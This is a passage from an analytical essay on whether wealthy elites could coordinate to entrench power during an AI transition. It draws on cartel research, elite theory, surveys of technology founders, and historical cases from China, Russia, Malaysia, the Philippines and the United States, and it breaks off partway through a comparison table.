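People who will deal with one another again can punish anyone who cheats. The best evidence on how well this works comes from cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. Each member is tempted to undercut the others slightly and take their customers. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews the theory and dozens of cases.

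In a simple version of the theory, *n* equal firms share a monopoly profit in every period. A firm that cheats takes nearly the whole profit once, after which the cartel collapses and nobody earns anything extra. Let *δ* be the value today of a dollar due next period. If the firms expect to go on dealing indefinitely, cheating doesn't pay as long as

1/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *n*, or equivalently *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

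For a deal between two firms to hold, a dollar next period must be worth at least 50 cents to them today. The minimum rises to 90 cents with ten firms and 99 cents with a hundred, so repeated dealing, too, works better in small groups. It also requires that members can still punish one another later, so a deal can fail if one of them will soon be too powerful to punish.

Levenstein and Suslow find that cartels last about five years on average. The averages in individual studies range from 3.7 to 10 years, and durations vary widely within each study. Many cartels collapse in less than a year, while others last for decades. A price agreement among producers of aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, lasted only from January to November 1990 because one major firm refused to cooperate. A cartel in sorbates, which are food preservatives, ran from 1979 to 1997, and the De Beers diamond cartel lasted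 about a century before its first breakdown.

These figures come only from known cartels. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* collects published estimates of the share of cartels that authorities discover, and most lie between 10 and 33 percent. The undiscovered majority could be longer-lived or shorter-lived than the known ones. The average duration also changes with the sample. Zhou, in *Evaluating Leniency*, gives eight years for a later set of 1990s cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied.

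Cheating breaks up some cartels, but Levenstein and Suslow find that cartels more often fail because high prices attract new firms or because members disagree over how to adjust the deal when conditions change. Members of successful cartels monitor one another closely, for example by selling through a joint agency or reporting their sales regularly. In some cartels, senior executives set policy while lower-level managers do the routine checking. In some industries, cartels formed again after a collapse and lasted longer each time, which suggests that the members had learned from earlier failures.

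In *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, their later analysis of international cartels, Levenstein and Suslow report that cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. Those with a plan for compensating members when demand changed were significantly less likely to break up. Retaliation may not have caused the collapses, since a cartel already in trouble has more cheats to punish.

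A campaign against a tax should be easier to hold together than a cartel. When one firm cheats on a price agreement, it takes sales from the others. A billionaire who doesn't donate takes nothing from those who do, so the campaign can survive without him. Olson similarly argues that lobbies welcome as many members as they can get, whereas a price agreement usually needs every firm in the market, which lets a single holdout demand most of the gains. Political donors can also organize legally, so they can meet openly and sign contracts, and they can often look up who has given what.

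A pact to keep rivals short of computing power would be much more like a cartel, and high prices would attract new suppliers and tempt members to cheat. Even so, the pact might not break in time, since a typical cartel lasts longer than a fast transition would. However, these studies measure how long agreements last, not how long they take to reach.

### What concentrated wealth can't settle

Moving wealth from 10,000 people to eight reduces free riding. Each owner has more to gain from a campaign, and some would pay for one alone. The owners can also see who has contributed, and they need fewer conversations to reach a deal. Olson's evidence from the 1960s may therefore not hold today, because billionaires now supply a much larger share of political money and some campaigns need only one willing donor.

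When rich people disagree over aims, concentrated wealth can turn the disagreement into an expensive fight, as it did when billionaires spent heavily against one another in Illinois. Suppose five of the eight oppose the wealth tax and three support it. Any one of them could pay for their side's campaign. If their wealth were spread among thousands of heirs with the same opinions, free riding would leave both sides short of money.

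Even the five who oppose the tax may want different things. A technology founder might accept a compromise that exempted shares in private companies, while a property developer would want one that exempted land. Each could block the other's compromise, hoping for a better one. The cartel evidence suggests this is a serious risk, since firms that all want higher prices often quarrel over how to share the gains.

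Large donors also have less need to compromise. Someone with $40 million has to join an organisation and accept much of its programme to have any influence on national policy, while someone with $50 billion can set up his own and pursue exactly the version of the policy he prefers. He doesn't need other rich people's money, but he may still have to fight them if they want something else.

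## How deeply do ideology, nation, ethnic group and faith divide the rich?

A group that could get its way by acting together has little power while its members want different things. The political scientist Robert Dahl made this point in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), against writers who thought a small elite ran the United States. He argued that a group's political effectiveness depends on its potential for control, meaning what it could bring about if its members agreed, and its potential for unity, meaning how likely they are to agree on a goal and the steps towards it.

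His example was the American military. If officers and their subordinates all wanted a dictatorship, they could set one up without help from business leaders or politicians. They have never agreed to, so they do not rule the country despite their enormous potential for control.

An AI transition would raise the rich's potential for control. Their potential for unity is the subject of premise 2 of the reply, that ideology, nation, ethnic group and faith divide them.

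### How would anyone know that a ruling elite exists?

Dahl complained that believers in a ruling elite could protect the idea from any evidence. If a city's visible leaders turn out not to run it, a believer can say that hidden leaders do, and if those don't either, that someone stands behind them. He proposed a test with three conditions:

1. The supposed elite is a well-defined group.
2. There is a fair sample of important political decisions in which the elite's preferences conflict with those of any other likely group.
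3. In those decisions, the elite regularly gets its way.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. If the rich and everyone else both want a bridge, building it doesn't show who has power.

One of Dahl's targets was the sociologist C. Wright Mills, whose book *The Power Elite* (1956) described the heads of large corporations, the federal government and the military as a small and fairly cohesive group. *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research, and the Failures of Mainstream Political Science* (Domhoff, 2007) explains that Mills thought they were held together by similar social backgrounds, similar experience of running large organisations, and a sense of common interests. Generals and senators also retired into company boardrooms, and executives joined the cabinet.

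The sociologist G. William Domhoff defines the ruling class as the richest 0.5 to 1 percent of the population, who meet on company boards and in social clubs, according to Howard Community College's textbook *Theories of Power and Society*. In the United States that is roughly 1.7 to 3.4 million people. Most of them will never meet each other, so shared clubs can't be enough to unite them.

Domhoff's answer is the policy-planning network, his term for a set of foundations, think tanks and discussion groups that corporate leaders pay for and oversee. He developed the idea partly in reply to the political scientist Grant McConnell, who had argued in 1966 that business was too fragmented to dominate politics except briefly and for limited aims. Domhoff accepts that individual industries lobby for narrow favours, but says the network works out positions on questions that concern business as a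 whole. He finds the network itself divided between a moderate conservative wing and an ultraconservative one. He also says that when a company loses in Washington, it usually loses to another industry and only rarely to unions and liberals, which is a sign that business is strong but also that industries often fight each other.

Dahl objected that Mills had never examined a range of specific decisions to see who won. Domhoff thinks decisions are the hardest evidence to interpret, because politicians hide what they did or take credit for what they didn't do, and the archives open years later. He tried to show this in New Haven, the city Dahl had studied to argue that no single group was in charge. Domhoff used Dahl's interviews, which Dahl gave him, and newly available papers. He concluded that landowners dominated the city and that Yale University had played a large part in winning federal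 money for it.

Dahl's test also misses proposals that are abandoned before a vote. For example, a finance minister might quietly drop a tax because she expects firms to invest elsewhere.

Researchers have come fairly close to running it. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 proposed changes in American policy, with polling on what people at different incomes thought of each. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that the middle class and the well-off agreed on about nine in ten of them. Where they disagreed, the well-off got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. That margin is too narrow to count as "regularly prevails". But "well-off" here means around the top tenth of incomes, so billionaires could have far more influence or want different things.

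### Disagreeing about society and agreeing about property

Rich people can disagree about how society should be run, including who should be president, whether abortion should be legal and how many immigrants to admit. They can also disagree about whether they should keep what they own, and only this disagreement directly weakens wealth defence.

The first kind matters more when a coalition has more questions to settle. Suppose a hundred billionaires split evenly over party, religion and immigration, and their positions on the three are unrelated. If 80 of them oppose a wealth tax, a campaign against it can recruit all 80. But a group that wanted to run the country would have to decide who governs, what schools teach and who may enter. Only about 12 of the hundred would share any given set of answers to those three questions, and each further even split would halve that number.

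People's opinions on different issues are correlated, so the real factions would be larger than if those opinions were independent. But the rich can evidently entrench their control by blocking taxes even when they are too divided to carry out a joint plan to govern the displaced population.

One measure of how much the rich agree about property comes from *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (Page, Bartels and Seawright, 2013), which reports interviews with 83 wealthy people in the Chicago area, whose median fortune was about $7.5 million. Only 17 percent of them thought the government should redistribute wealth through heavy taxes on the rich, compared with 52 percent of the general public. Only 35 percent thought the government should spend whatever it takes to give every child a really good public school, compared with 87 percent of the public. A sample of 83 can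 easily be off by 10 points in either direction, but not by the 35 and 52 points that separate the wealthy from the public here. It is less clear that people with $50 billion in California hold similar views.

Billionaires are almost impossible to survey. In an interview for *A Welcome New Twist on America's Tax Future*, Page says "you can't just knock on Bill Gates's door" and expect half an hour of his time. He and his colleagues instead collected the public statements and recorded actions of the 100 richest American billionaires. Their book, *Billionaires and Stealth Politics* (2018), reports that most of these billionaires said very little in public about taxes. Public statements are therefore a poor guide to what billionaires want, because those with unpopular opinions have the most reason to keep quiet.

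The best evidence of real disagreement comes from the technology industry. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, surveyed 691 founders and chief executives of technology companies in February 2017, along with 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public. They asked everyone to choose among four statements that combined a view on taxing the wealthy to pay for social programmes with a view on tightly regulating business. Adding up the answers gives the share of each group on either question:

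| Group | Would tax the wealthy for social programmes | Would not tightly regulate business |
|---|---|---|
| Technology entrepreneurs | 78% | 79% |
| Democratic donors | 97% | 36% |
| Republican donors | 24% | 96% |
| Millionaires in the general public | 62% | 59% |

Technology entrepreneurs side with Democratic donors on taxes and with Republican donors on regulation. Among the entrepreneurs, 82 percent thought the government should make it easier to fire workers. Some 74 percent wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18 percent of Democratic donors.

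Limits on automation are a kind of regulation, so if the 2017 pattern held in an AI transition, technology founders and Republican donors would be natural allies against such limits. They would disagree later, over how to tax the proceeds. That disagreement would do more to protect the public's claim on the proceeds than to protect jobs.

The founders seem to dislike regulation out of sincere belief and not only self-interest. Broockman and colleagues asked half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to charge more when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among the technology entrepreneurs, 93 percent thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96 percent thought the florists' was, though presumably few of them had a financial interest in florists. About six in ten ordinary Democrats and Republicans thought the florists were being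 unfair. Rivals find it harder to compromise on sincere beliefs than on interests, so this finding supports premise 2 where the rich disagree and counts against it where they share the belief.

When rich people say in surveys that they would pay more tax, their answers deserve more suspicion, because giving them doesn't commit anyone to paying. Broockman and colleagues asked about taxes on people making more than $250,000 or $1 million a year, and 83 percent of the entrepreneurs supported higher taxes on the $1 million group. But most of a successful founder's wealth is in shares, which produce no taxable income until he sells them. He could support a very high income tax and still fight hard against a wealth tax.

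The sample is also very different from the people who worry critics of AI companies. Only 16 percent of the founders replied. The typical founder was a millionaire running a firm with about 100 employees, and the "millionaires in the general public" were only about 70 people who took an online survey. Both groups answered almost six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Where the richest put their money

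Donations at least cost the donor money, and Bonica, McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal used them to place the richest Americans on a left-right scale in *Why Hasn't Democracy Slowed Rising Inequality?* (2013). They found plenty of people on both sides, with people from the technology industry making up a large part of the left. Broockman and colleagues report that the industry's share of the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans tripled over several decades, and that the technology people on the list had long given more to Democrats than to Republicans.

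In Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, Neil Malhotra asked what such donors would do about issues on which they disagreed with their party. He used the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "voice", pressing for change from inside, and "exit", leaving to compete with the party from outside.

Billionaires funded opposing sides in the 2024 US election. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Donald Trump and other Republicans, roughly a tenth of all billionaires' political giving that year. Michael Bloomberg, the founder of the financial data company, gave about $50 million to help Kamala Harris. Krugman cites a *New York Times* report that Musk gave even more for the 2026 midterms than he had in 2024.

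A survey can find that most rich people support one party even when most of their donations go to the other. In Broockman's survey, 75 percent of technology entrepreneurs had supported Hillary Clinton and 9 percent Trump. If 75 founders each gave $10,000 to one party and a single billionaire gave $250 million to the other, the first party would have $750,000. A division among the rich protects the public only while the largest donors are on both sides, and one person can change that within a single election cycle.

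Party donations are also weak evidence of where the rich stand on property, because a donor may back a party for its position on Israel or abortion and merely tolerate its tax policy. Better evidence is what rich people do when a vote is about their own wealth or companies. In 2026, AI donors in that position funded opposite sides.

### Nation

Since 2020, Chinese billionaires have learned how little control their money gives them. In October 2020 Jack Ma, founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Within two weeks the regulators stopped his payments company, Ant Group, from selling shares in what would have been the largest stock market listing in history, worth more than $34 billion. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months.

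Regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in April 2021. In July the government banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren in school subjects, which destroyed most of the value of a large industry. In August China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for "common prosperity" and for high earners to give more back to society, and Alibaba soon promised 100 billion yuan to that cause. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. Two years later, when the economy was weak and the government wanted private investment again, Xi invited him to a meeting of business leaders.

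Most of these people kept enormous fortunes, but they lost any independent say in politics without putting up an organised public fight. In Dahl's terms, their potential for unity hardly mattered because their potential for control was so low. A government that commands the courts, the police and the banks can deal with rich people one at a time.

A Chinese AI company owner therefore can't make a binding promise to an American one. If the two agreed to keep computing power away from newcomers and the Communist Party then decided it wanted more suppliers, the Chinese owner would have to break the agreement. The American would know this in advance. The American has a weaker form of the same problem, since Washington decides which chips can go to China. A pact among the world's rich against their own governments looks very unlikely.

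A pact between the governments would need two parties to agree instead of hundreds, and it could protect owners whom both governments found useful. But those owners would then hold their wealth by government permission, as Ma does, and officials would have lasting control.

National divisions also don't matter for much of what the rich might want. An American owner can try to defeat an American wealth tax without the consent of Chinese owners. A foreign rival can even help, because owners from both parties can argue that taxing or slowing AI companies would let China overtake the US.

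### Ethnic group

People from different ethnic groups might fail to cooperate because they want different things or don't care about one another. Or they might want the same thing but doubt that anyone would punish a cheat from the other group. The difference matters here because the rich can pay for enforcement but can't easily use money to change what people want.

In *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?* (2007), Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues designed experiments to tell these explanations apart. They recruited 300 randomly chosen residents of a poor, ethnically mixed part of Kampala, Uganda, where services such as security and drain maintenance depend largely on what neighbours contribute voluntarily.

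They found no sign that the groups wanted different things. Members of different groups gave much the same answers when asked whether security, drainage or rubbish collection should come first, and how to pay for it. People also did not care more about their own group. Each participant received ten coins, worth about a day's income, to divide in secret with two strangers shown in photographs. Participants gave no more to strangers from their own group than to others. Any advantage that pairs from the same group had at a puzzle they could solve only by talking was small enough to be explained by chance.

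But when the strangers could see who was giving, people who had acted selfishly in an earlier game gave 23 to 52 shillings more to members of their own group. The average gift was about 226 shillings.

Another game resembled a real public good. Two players each held a 1,000-shilling note and could keep it or put it into a shared pot, which grew by half and paid out equally to both. If both contributed, each got 1,500. If only one did, that player got 750 and the other got 1,750, so each did better by free riding. Players were 18 percentage points more likely to contribute when the other belonged to their own group, and among the selfish players the gap was 29 points.

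Habyarimana and colleagues then added a third player, who could pay to wipe out the earnings of anyone who misbehaved. Contributions rose from 56 to 62 percent, and the ethnic gap disappeared. The researchers had expected the threat of punishment to matter more within a group, but the result still fits their overall explanation that people cooperate within their own group because they expect others to return the favour and to punish cheats. A separate test suggested that punishment is also easier within a group. When the researchers sent 148 participants to find a stranger from a photograph and a name, 43 percent succeeded if the stranger was from their own group and 28 percent if not.

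*Ethnic Identity, Collective Action and Conflict*, the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's summary of the project, adds that such norms may be easier to change than deep hatred would be.

The players were poor, mostly strangers to one another, and playing for a day's income. Nobody has run the experiment on billionaires. The rich can find and punish one another more easily, through lawyers, contracts, credit checks and mutual acquaintances. If an outside enforcer can close the gap in Kampala, a court can probably close it among the rich. So ethnic differences should be a small obstacle to anything the rich can do legally, such as funding a campaign or a lobby group.

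A common background would help most with illegal acts, because no court will enforce a promise to help overturn an election, so conspirators have to rely on people they already trust. The economic historian Avner Greif describes how Jewish traders in the eleventh-century Mediterranean used their common background this way. They relied on agents in distant ports, and all refused to employ an agent who had cheated any one of them. An ethnically mixed elite might therefore be quite good at lobbying but have trouble organizing a conspiracy.

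### Faith

There is very little systematic evidence on religion and the politics of the very rich, and the clearest cases are individual ones. Tim Dunn and Farris Wilks, two Texas oil billionaires who also preach, have spent heavily to unseat Republicans they consider too moderate. Technology entrepreneurs would be unlikely to join their social causes, since in Broockman's survey 96 percent of them supported same-sex marriage and 79 percent saw abortion as a matter of personal choice.

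But groups that Dunn and Wilks fund also campaign for lower taxes, which rich people of any religion or none can support. Both men backed the campaign in Texas for school vouchers, which let parents spend public money on private schools. Jeff Yass, a libertarian trader from Pennsylvania who gave Texas's governor $6 million, backed it too, and the three men didn't have to agree on why they wanted vouchers.

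Religion could divide AI owners more directly if religious teaching covered what they should do about AI. Pope Leo XIV made this the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter on Catholic teaching published on 25 May 2026 (LaPresse, 2026). Vatican News' *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'* quotes Leo as writing that technology is not "inherently evil" but is "never neutral", because it takes on the character of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. On that view, who owns an AI system is a moral question even if the system works perfectly.

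Vatican officials applied the principle of subsidiarity to AI in an earlier document, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025). Subsidiarity is the Catholic idea that larger institutions should leave to smaller ones whatever the smaller ones can do for themselves. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* explains that the officials wanted decisions about regulating AI to be spread across many levels of society. That is hard to reconcile with control by a few companies or by one powerful government.

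Rich Christians don't all agree with the Vatican. Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor who co-founded the software company Palantir, warned in a 2025 lecture series on the Antichrist that fear of AI and other catastrophes could persuade people to accept a tyrannical world government. Thiel and the Vatican both start from Christian ideas about the concentration of power but reach nearly opposite views on regulation.

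Pope Leo cannot make a Catholic billionaire obey him, and Catholic teaching leaves room for disagreement. It accepts private property but holds that owners owe something to everyone else, so a Catholic owner could agree with every point in the encyclical and still oppose a particular tax. The encyclical may matter more to people without fortunes, because it gives Catholics in Brazil, Poland and the Philippines a common position on AI that nobody had to negotiate. Owners have no comparable document.

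Pope Leo XIV seems less worried about whether the powerful can organise than about whether everyone else will. In a passage in Opus Dei's *"Magnifica Humanitas," Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical* (2026), he describes a "rapid phase of transition" in which some people compete for the future of the new technologies while most are "watching and waiting".

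## When have divided wealthy groups united, and how long did it last?

Malay politicians and Chinese businessmen in Malaysia, competing corporations in the United States, and feuding bankers in Russia all united despite having reasons to distrust one another. The Russian bankers took a few months to unite and were fighting one another again a year after they won. The Malaysians took about five years, and their coalition then governed for more than four decades. Premise 3 of the reply is that divided people need time to act together, and these cases give some idea of how much.

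### Southeast Asia: pacts against unrest

In *Ordering Power* (2010), Slater studies seven Southeast Asian countries to explain why elites act together in some and not in others. His elites are officials, army officers and party leaders as well as the rich. He assumes that they start out in factions, which are personal alliances that compete for wealth, power and status and often differ little over policy.

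Slater thinks the usual explanation for why such people support a dictator, that he rewards them with contracts, licences and jobs, is incomplete. A ruler can't reliably hand out rewards until he controls a functioning state, and he needs officials and soldiers to cooperate to build one. Olson's selective incentives have the same weakness, because somebody has to organise a group before it can offer its members anything.

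Slater argues that elites unite out of fear. They form what he calls a protection pact, a broad coalition that accepts a stronger state and tighter authoritarian control as a defence against mass unrest. They do so when the unrest seems "endemic and unmanageable", meaning that they expect it to come back and doubt that a fairly open political system can contain it. If they expect a wave of strikes to pass, they carry on feuding. Members of a pact may still despise one another. In Slater's account, elites most fear unrest that reaches cities, demands redistribution, or sets religious and ethnic communities against each other.

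Ethnicity and religion divided Malaysia's elites. Malays, who are Muslim, held most of the political power, while ethnic Chinese, most of whom are not Muslim, owned much of private business. In the election of May 1969, the governing Alliance of a Malay, a Chinese and an Indian party lost a lot of ground. Three days later, rioting broke out in Kuala Lumpur, killing 196 people by the official count, most of them Chinese. The government suspended parliament until 1971, and by 1974 it had brought most of the opposition parties into a larger coalition, the Barisan Nasional (National Front).

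Chinese owners in Malaysia paid for the new order. A programme that began in 1971 aimed to raise Malay ownership of company shares from about 2 percent to 30 percent within 20 years. Few Chinese owners probably welcomed it, but they could have lost more in another riot.

Malaysia's ruling coalition stayed in power until it lost the 2018 election. Its three founding parties had worked together across ethnic lines since the 1950s, when the country was fighting a communist insurgency, so the riots of 1969 strengthened an existing alliance. Singapore went through riots, strikes and a struggle with the left in the 1950s and early 1960s, and the People's Action Party has governed there since 1959.

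Slater rates Malaysia and Singapore high, and the Philippines low, on state capacity, ruling-party strength, army cohesion and the durability of authoritarian rule. If ethnic and religious divisions were what kept elites apart, the Philippine elite should have been more united than Malaysia's, because its wealthy families were mostly Catholic and had milder ethnic divisions.

The Philippines had communist rebels, around 1950 and again from 1969, but they fought mainly in the countryside, and factory owners in Manila could reasonably expect the army to deal with them. Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law in 1972 but never won the lasting loyalty of the rich. After a gunman killed the opposition leader Benigno Aquino at Manila airport in 1983, business executives joined protests against Marcos. In February 1986 the defence minister and a senior general changed sides, and Marcos fled.

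Fear of unrest may not fully explain the difference between the two countries. By 1984 the Philippine economy was shrinking badly and Marcos had taken companies away from rival families, while Malaysia's economy had grown quickly for most of the previous 15 years. Rich people are more patient with a government that is making them richer. Still, the comparison is some evidence against premise 2, at least for ethnic and religious divisions.

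A protection pact is also expensive for the rich, because it gives rulers more leverage to tax them. In one ranking of more than a hundred countries by income and corporate tax revenue relative to national income in the early 1990s, Malaysia and Singapore fall in the second quarter and the Philippines in the third. Each quarter covers a wide range, so the actual gap could be small, but the reasoning about leverage applies to AI owners too. If they backed a much stronger government out of fear of the displaced population, that government could tax them more easily.

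Slater separates pacts from protection rackets, a distinction he takes from the sociologist Charles Tilly. A racketeer creates the danger that he sells protection against. A politician who wanted the support of nervous AI owners would have a similar reason to provoke or exaggerate unrest among displaced workers.

### The United States: unity that victory made unnecessary

In the 1970s, American corporate leaders organised without facing anything like the Kuala Lumpur riots. The rich in this case were the chief executives and directors of large corporations, who were mostly well-paid managers, with few billionaires among them.

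American business leaders ran companies that competed for customers and wanted different things from the federal government, and they disagreed about unions and the role of the state. Mizruchi (2007), in *Power without Efficacy*, describes a moderate group that formed after the Second World War around organisations such as the Committee for Economic Development. It accepted unions, regulation and the occasional tax increase for the sake of a stable economy. Small businesses and the National Association of Manufacturers were much less willing to make such compromises.

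Mizruchi attributes the moderates' attitude to unions, government and banks rather than generosity. Strong unions and an active government limited what companies could get away with. The big commercial banks lent to every industry, so they had an interest in the whole economy, and the heads of many large corporations sat on their boards. The banks could therefore mediate between industries and discipline a businessman who behaved erratically.

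The arrangement broke down in the 1970s. Inflation rose, foreign competitors took sales, and the 1973 energy crisis caused a recession. President Nixon had also created two regulators, one for the environment and one for workplace safety, despite opposition from many large corporations. In 1972 chief executives founded the Business Roundtable, which was explicitly a lobbying organisation, as Bookforum's *Born to Run Things* explains.

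In *Winner-Take-All Politics* (2010), the political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson document the growth in corporate political activity that followed. In 1971, 175 companies had registered lobbyists in Washington, and by 1982 almost 2,500 did. The number of corporations with public affairs offices there grew from 100 in 1968 to more than 500 in 1978. Corporate political action committees increased from fewer than 300 in 1976 to more than 1,200 in 1980.

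More lobbyists don't necessarily mean more unity, since each could be asking for something different. Two fights in 1978 are better evidence of unity. Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress, and unions thought they were almost certain to win a bill to loosen restrictions on them, but a massive business campaign defeated it. Business also stopped a consumer protection agency that President Carter had proposed. These first big joint victories came about six years after the Roundtable's founding, and the whole mobilisation took about a decade.

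The unity didn't last long after that. In 1983, with the federal deficit nearly three times the largest under any earlier president, the Roundtable asked the government to delay the last part of Ronald Reagan's tax cut, although its members stood to gain from the cut. When Congress rewrote the tax code three years later, companies came to Washington one after another to ask for special treatment. Under George W. Bush, tax cuts again helped produce record deficits, and this time the Roundtable complained about the deficit but never asked for a tax increase.

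Mizruchi thinks the group broke up because it had succeeded. Once business had weakened the unions and the regulators, companies could look after themselves, and the group "no longer needed to be organized" (Mizruchi and Hyman 2014, *Elite fragmentation and the decline of the United States*). It also broke up because large firms found ways to borrow without the banks, and because a wave of takeovers in the 1980s left chief executives unsure whether they would still have a job the next month. Companies stopped acting together but mostly didn't fight each other.

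Sociologists have argued about this fracturing since Mizruchi (2013) published a book on it. Domhoff calls the bank boards a "purported" meeting place and the fracturing "putative". He also reports the dates the argument relies on: the banks began to lose their central position in the 1990s, and links between company boards in general declined from the early 2000s. If those dates are right, both changes came too late to explain why companies were already lobbying separately in 1986. Mizruchi's 2007 draft puts the start of the banks' decline in the 1980s, which fits better, but victory and the takeovers look like stronger explanations.

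*The Collective Organization of America's Business Leaders*, a 2023 French journal article, describes both sides of the debate, in which shared directors matter a great deal. In its summary of Mizruchi's account, shared directors were the main thing that held the elite together.

But executives can also meet outside company boards, so fewer shared directors need not mean less agreement. Cronin (2016), in *The Rise and Decline of the Business Roundtable?*, points out that the Roundtable has long been good at compromise and retreat, which some observers have read as a sign that its time has passed. In *Fractured?*, his reply to the critic Andrew Collins, Mizruchi still finds the evidence for continued unity insufficient.

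The Roundtable could still campaign when its members had enough to gain. In 2017 it pushed hard for the law that cut the federal corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent.

This history suggests that a divided elite can still do harm. Mizruchi and Hyman describe corporations that could no longer act together but were increasingly able to win favours individually. Over the same decades, the top 1 percent's share of American wealth rose steeply. That increase has many causes, but the loss of unity clearly didn't prevent it. The united elite of the 1960s had also sometimes recommended higher taxes. When it broke up, the public lost a group of business leaders who could agree to a compromise and persuade others to accept it.

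### Russia: allies for one election

Russia's rich had almost no history of working together, because private fortunes had hardly existed before the late 1980s. *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) explains how the younger ones made their first money. Under Mikhail Gorbachev's partial reforms, people who could buy goods at low regulated prices and sell them at much higher market prices made a great deal of money. By 1992 most of these traders owned banks, trading companies or investment funds, so they had cash when the state began to sell its factories. By 2003, 22 business groups controlled about 40 percent of sales and employment in a sample of some 1,700 large firms.

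Russia's oligarchs were rivals for the same assets. In the "loans for shares" scheme of 1995, the government gave selected businessmen shares in 12 large companies as security for loans of about $800 million. It never repaid the loans, and the lenders then sold the shares, usually to themselves. *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman, 2010) finds that insiders rigged the auctions. More than once, a disqualified bidder tore open his envelope to show that he had offered far more than the winner. The bankers Mikhail Fridman and Pyotr Aven complained angrily that the organisers had shut them out.

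The scheme was smaller than its reputation suggests, since the shares made up only 8 to 10 percent of the value of the Russian stock market. Its timing mattered more than its size, because the businessmen made their loans before the presidential election of June 1996 but could sell the shares only after it. Many people expected the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, to beat Boris Yeltsin and cancel the deals. The investor George Soros recalls telling Boris Berezovsky, one of the lenders, that he "would hang from a lamppost" if Zyuganov won.

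Even businessmen who got nothing from loans for shares backed Yeltsin. Vladimir Gusinsky, for example, used his television network, NTV, to support the campaign. Journalists date his truce with Berezovsky, until then a bitter enemy, to the World Economic Forum in Davos in February 1996. Treisman doubts that the bankers needed loans for shares as a bribe to support Yeltsin, since they had plenty of other reasons to fear a return to communism.

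The alliance was never solid. In April, three months before Yeltsin won the election, the magnates appealed to all sides to cooperate and met Zyuganov to discuss it. They did this after officials had talked openly about repaying the loans and keeping the shares, and they may only have wanted to frighten the Kremlin.

A year later the government auctioned a stake in Svyazinvest, the state telecommunications company. Potanin, the banker who had devised the loans-for-shares scheme, won it. Gusinsky and Berezovsky used their newspapers and television stations to attack the officials responsible. By Treisman's account, they were furious because the auction had been honest. In a rigged sale, officials could have prevented a fight by arranging for each ally to win something. In an open auction the stake went to the highest bidder, and the others no longer had a Communist candidate to fear.

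Berezovsky boasted in 1996 that he and six other bankers controlled half the Russian economy. Treisman calculates that their main industrial companies had revenues of about 6 percent of GDP, and doubts that a fuller count would exceed 15 percent. If anything, the lower figures make the episode more worrying, because a few men with a modest share of the economy could still do a lot for a candidate through the television networks and banks they owned.

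Russia's oligarchs could do much less against a president who didn't need them. In July 2000 Vladimir Putin offered to leave the leading oligarchs' property alone if they paid their taxes and didn't use their political power against him. They had just taken over Russia's main business association and were using it to lobby for lower taxes, with some success. But the association couldn't protect Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main owner of the oil company Yukos, when the state arrested him in 2003 after he funded opposition parties. Zhuravskaya and Yakovlev note that several of the richest and most famous businessmen ended up in prison or exile. Guriev and Rachinsky concluded that the oligarchs were still economically powerful but no longer had any political influence.

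### Early winners who stop reform halfway

On one influential account, the bankers did their most lasting damage without needing much unity. *Winners Take All*, Hellman's 1998 article on the former communist countries, argues that the main political obstacle to economic reform was people who had already gained from it. Most economists had expected opposition from the losers, such as workers whose factories closed.

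In an invented example, a trader buys oil at home for a controlled price of $20 a tonne and sells it abroad for $100, making $80 a tonne. If the Communists return and close the border to him, he makes nothing. If reformers free the domestic price, it rises towards $100 and he makes almost nothing. He does best if reform stops where it is, and will spend part of his $80 to keep it there.

Economists call income of this kind, above what a competitive market would pay, a rent. A 1999 Carnegie Endowment paper on Russian rent-seeking finds extraordinary rents between 1991 and 1993, mostly from subsidised credit and from foreign trade like that in the example. Reforms brought these rents under control in 1994 and 1995, but then stagnated from 1996 to 1998. The stagnation began the year the bankers helped Yeltsin win, which fits Hellman's argument, but Yeltsin was also seriously ill and faced a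 hostile parliament.

According to Guriev and Rachinsky, Russia's oligarchs used their business association to lobby hardest for lower taxes and freer movement of capital. They put much less effort into banking reform or a strong competition authority, which would have helped new firms to challenge them. They split over joining the World Trade Organization, with steel exporters in favour and owners of car makers, banks and insurers against. The car makers had a veto, so they still won tariffs without the others' agreement. The tariffs let them charge an extra $2,000 to $4,000 on cars that sold for $4,000 to $8,000.

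Hellman also found that governments more exposed to pressure from voters tended to reform more fully than insulated ones. This suggests that elections can restrain early winners, which would help displaced people who can still vote. Slantchev (2005), in *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions*, contrasts Hellman's view that early winners block reform with the older view that short-term losers do, and points out that the two call for opposite policies. A government should shield reform from voters if losers are the danger, but expose it to voter pressure if winners are.

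An AI transition could produce early winners like the oil trader. A company licensed to run powerful AI systems might do best while licences were scarce, and so oppose both a ban and a rule that opened the market to everyone. Each such company could defend its own privilege without consulting the others.

### Does a shared threat unite the rich, and its removal divide them?

Lined up by the same four questions, the cases look like this:

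| Group | What divided it | What brought it together | Time to unite | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian elites | Ethnic group, faith, control of the state and of business | Riots in 1969, after an earlier insurgency | About five years, building on a 1950s alliance | Until the 2018 election |
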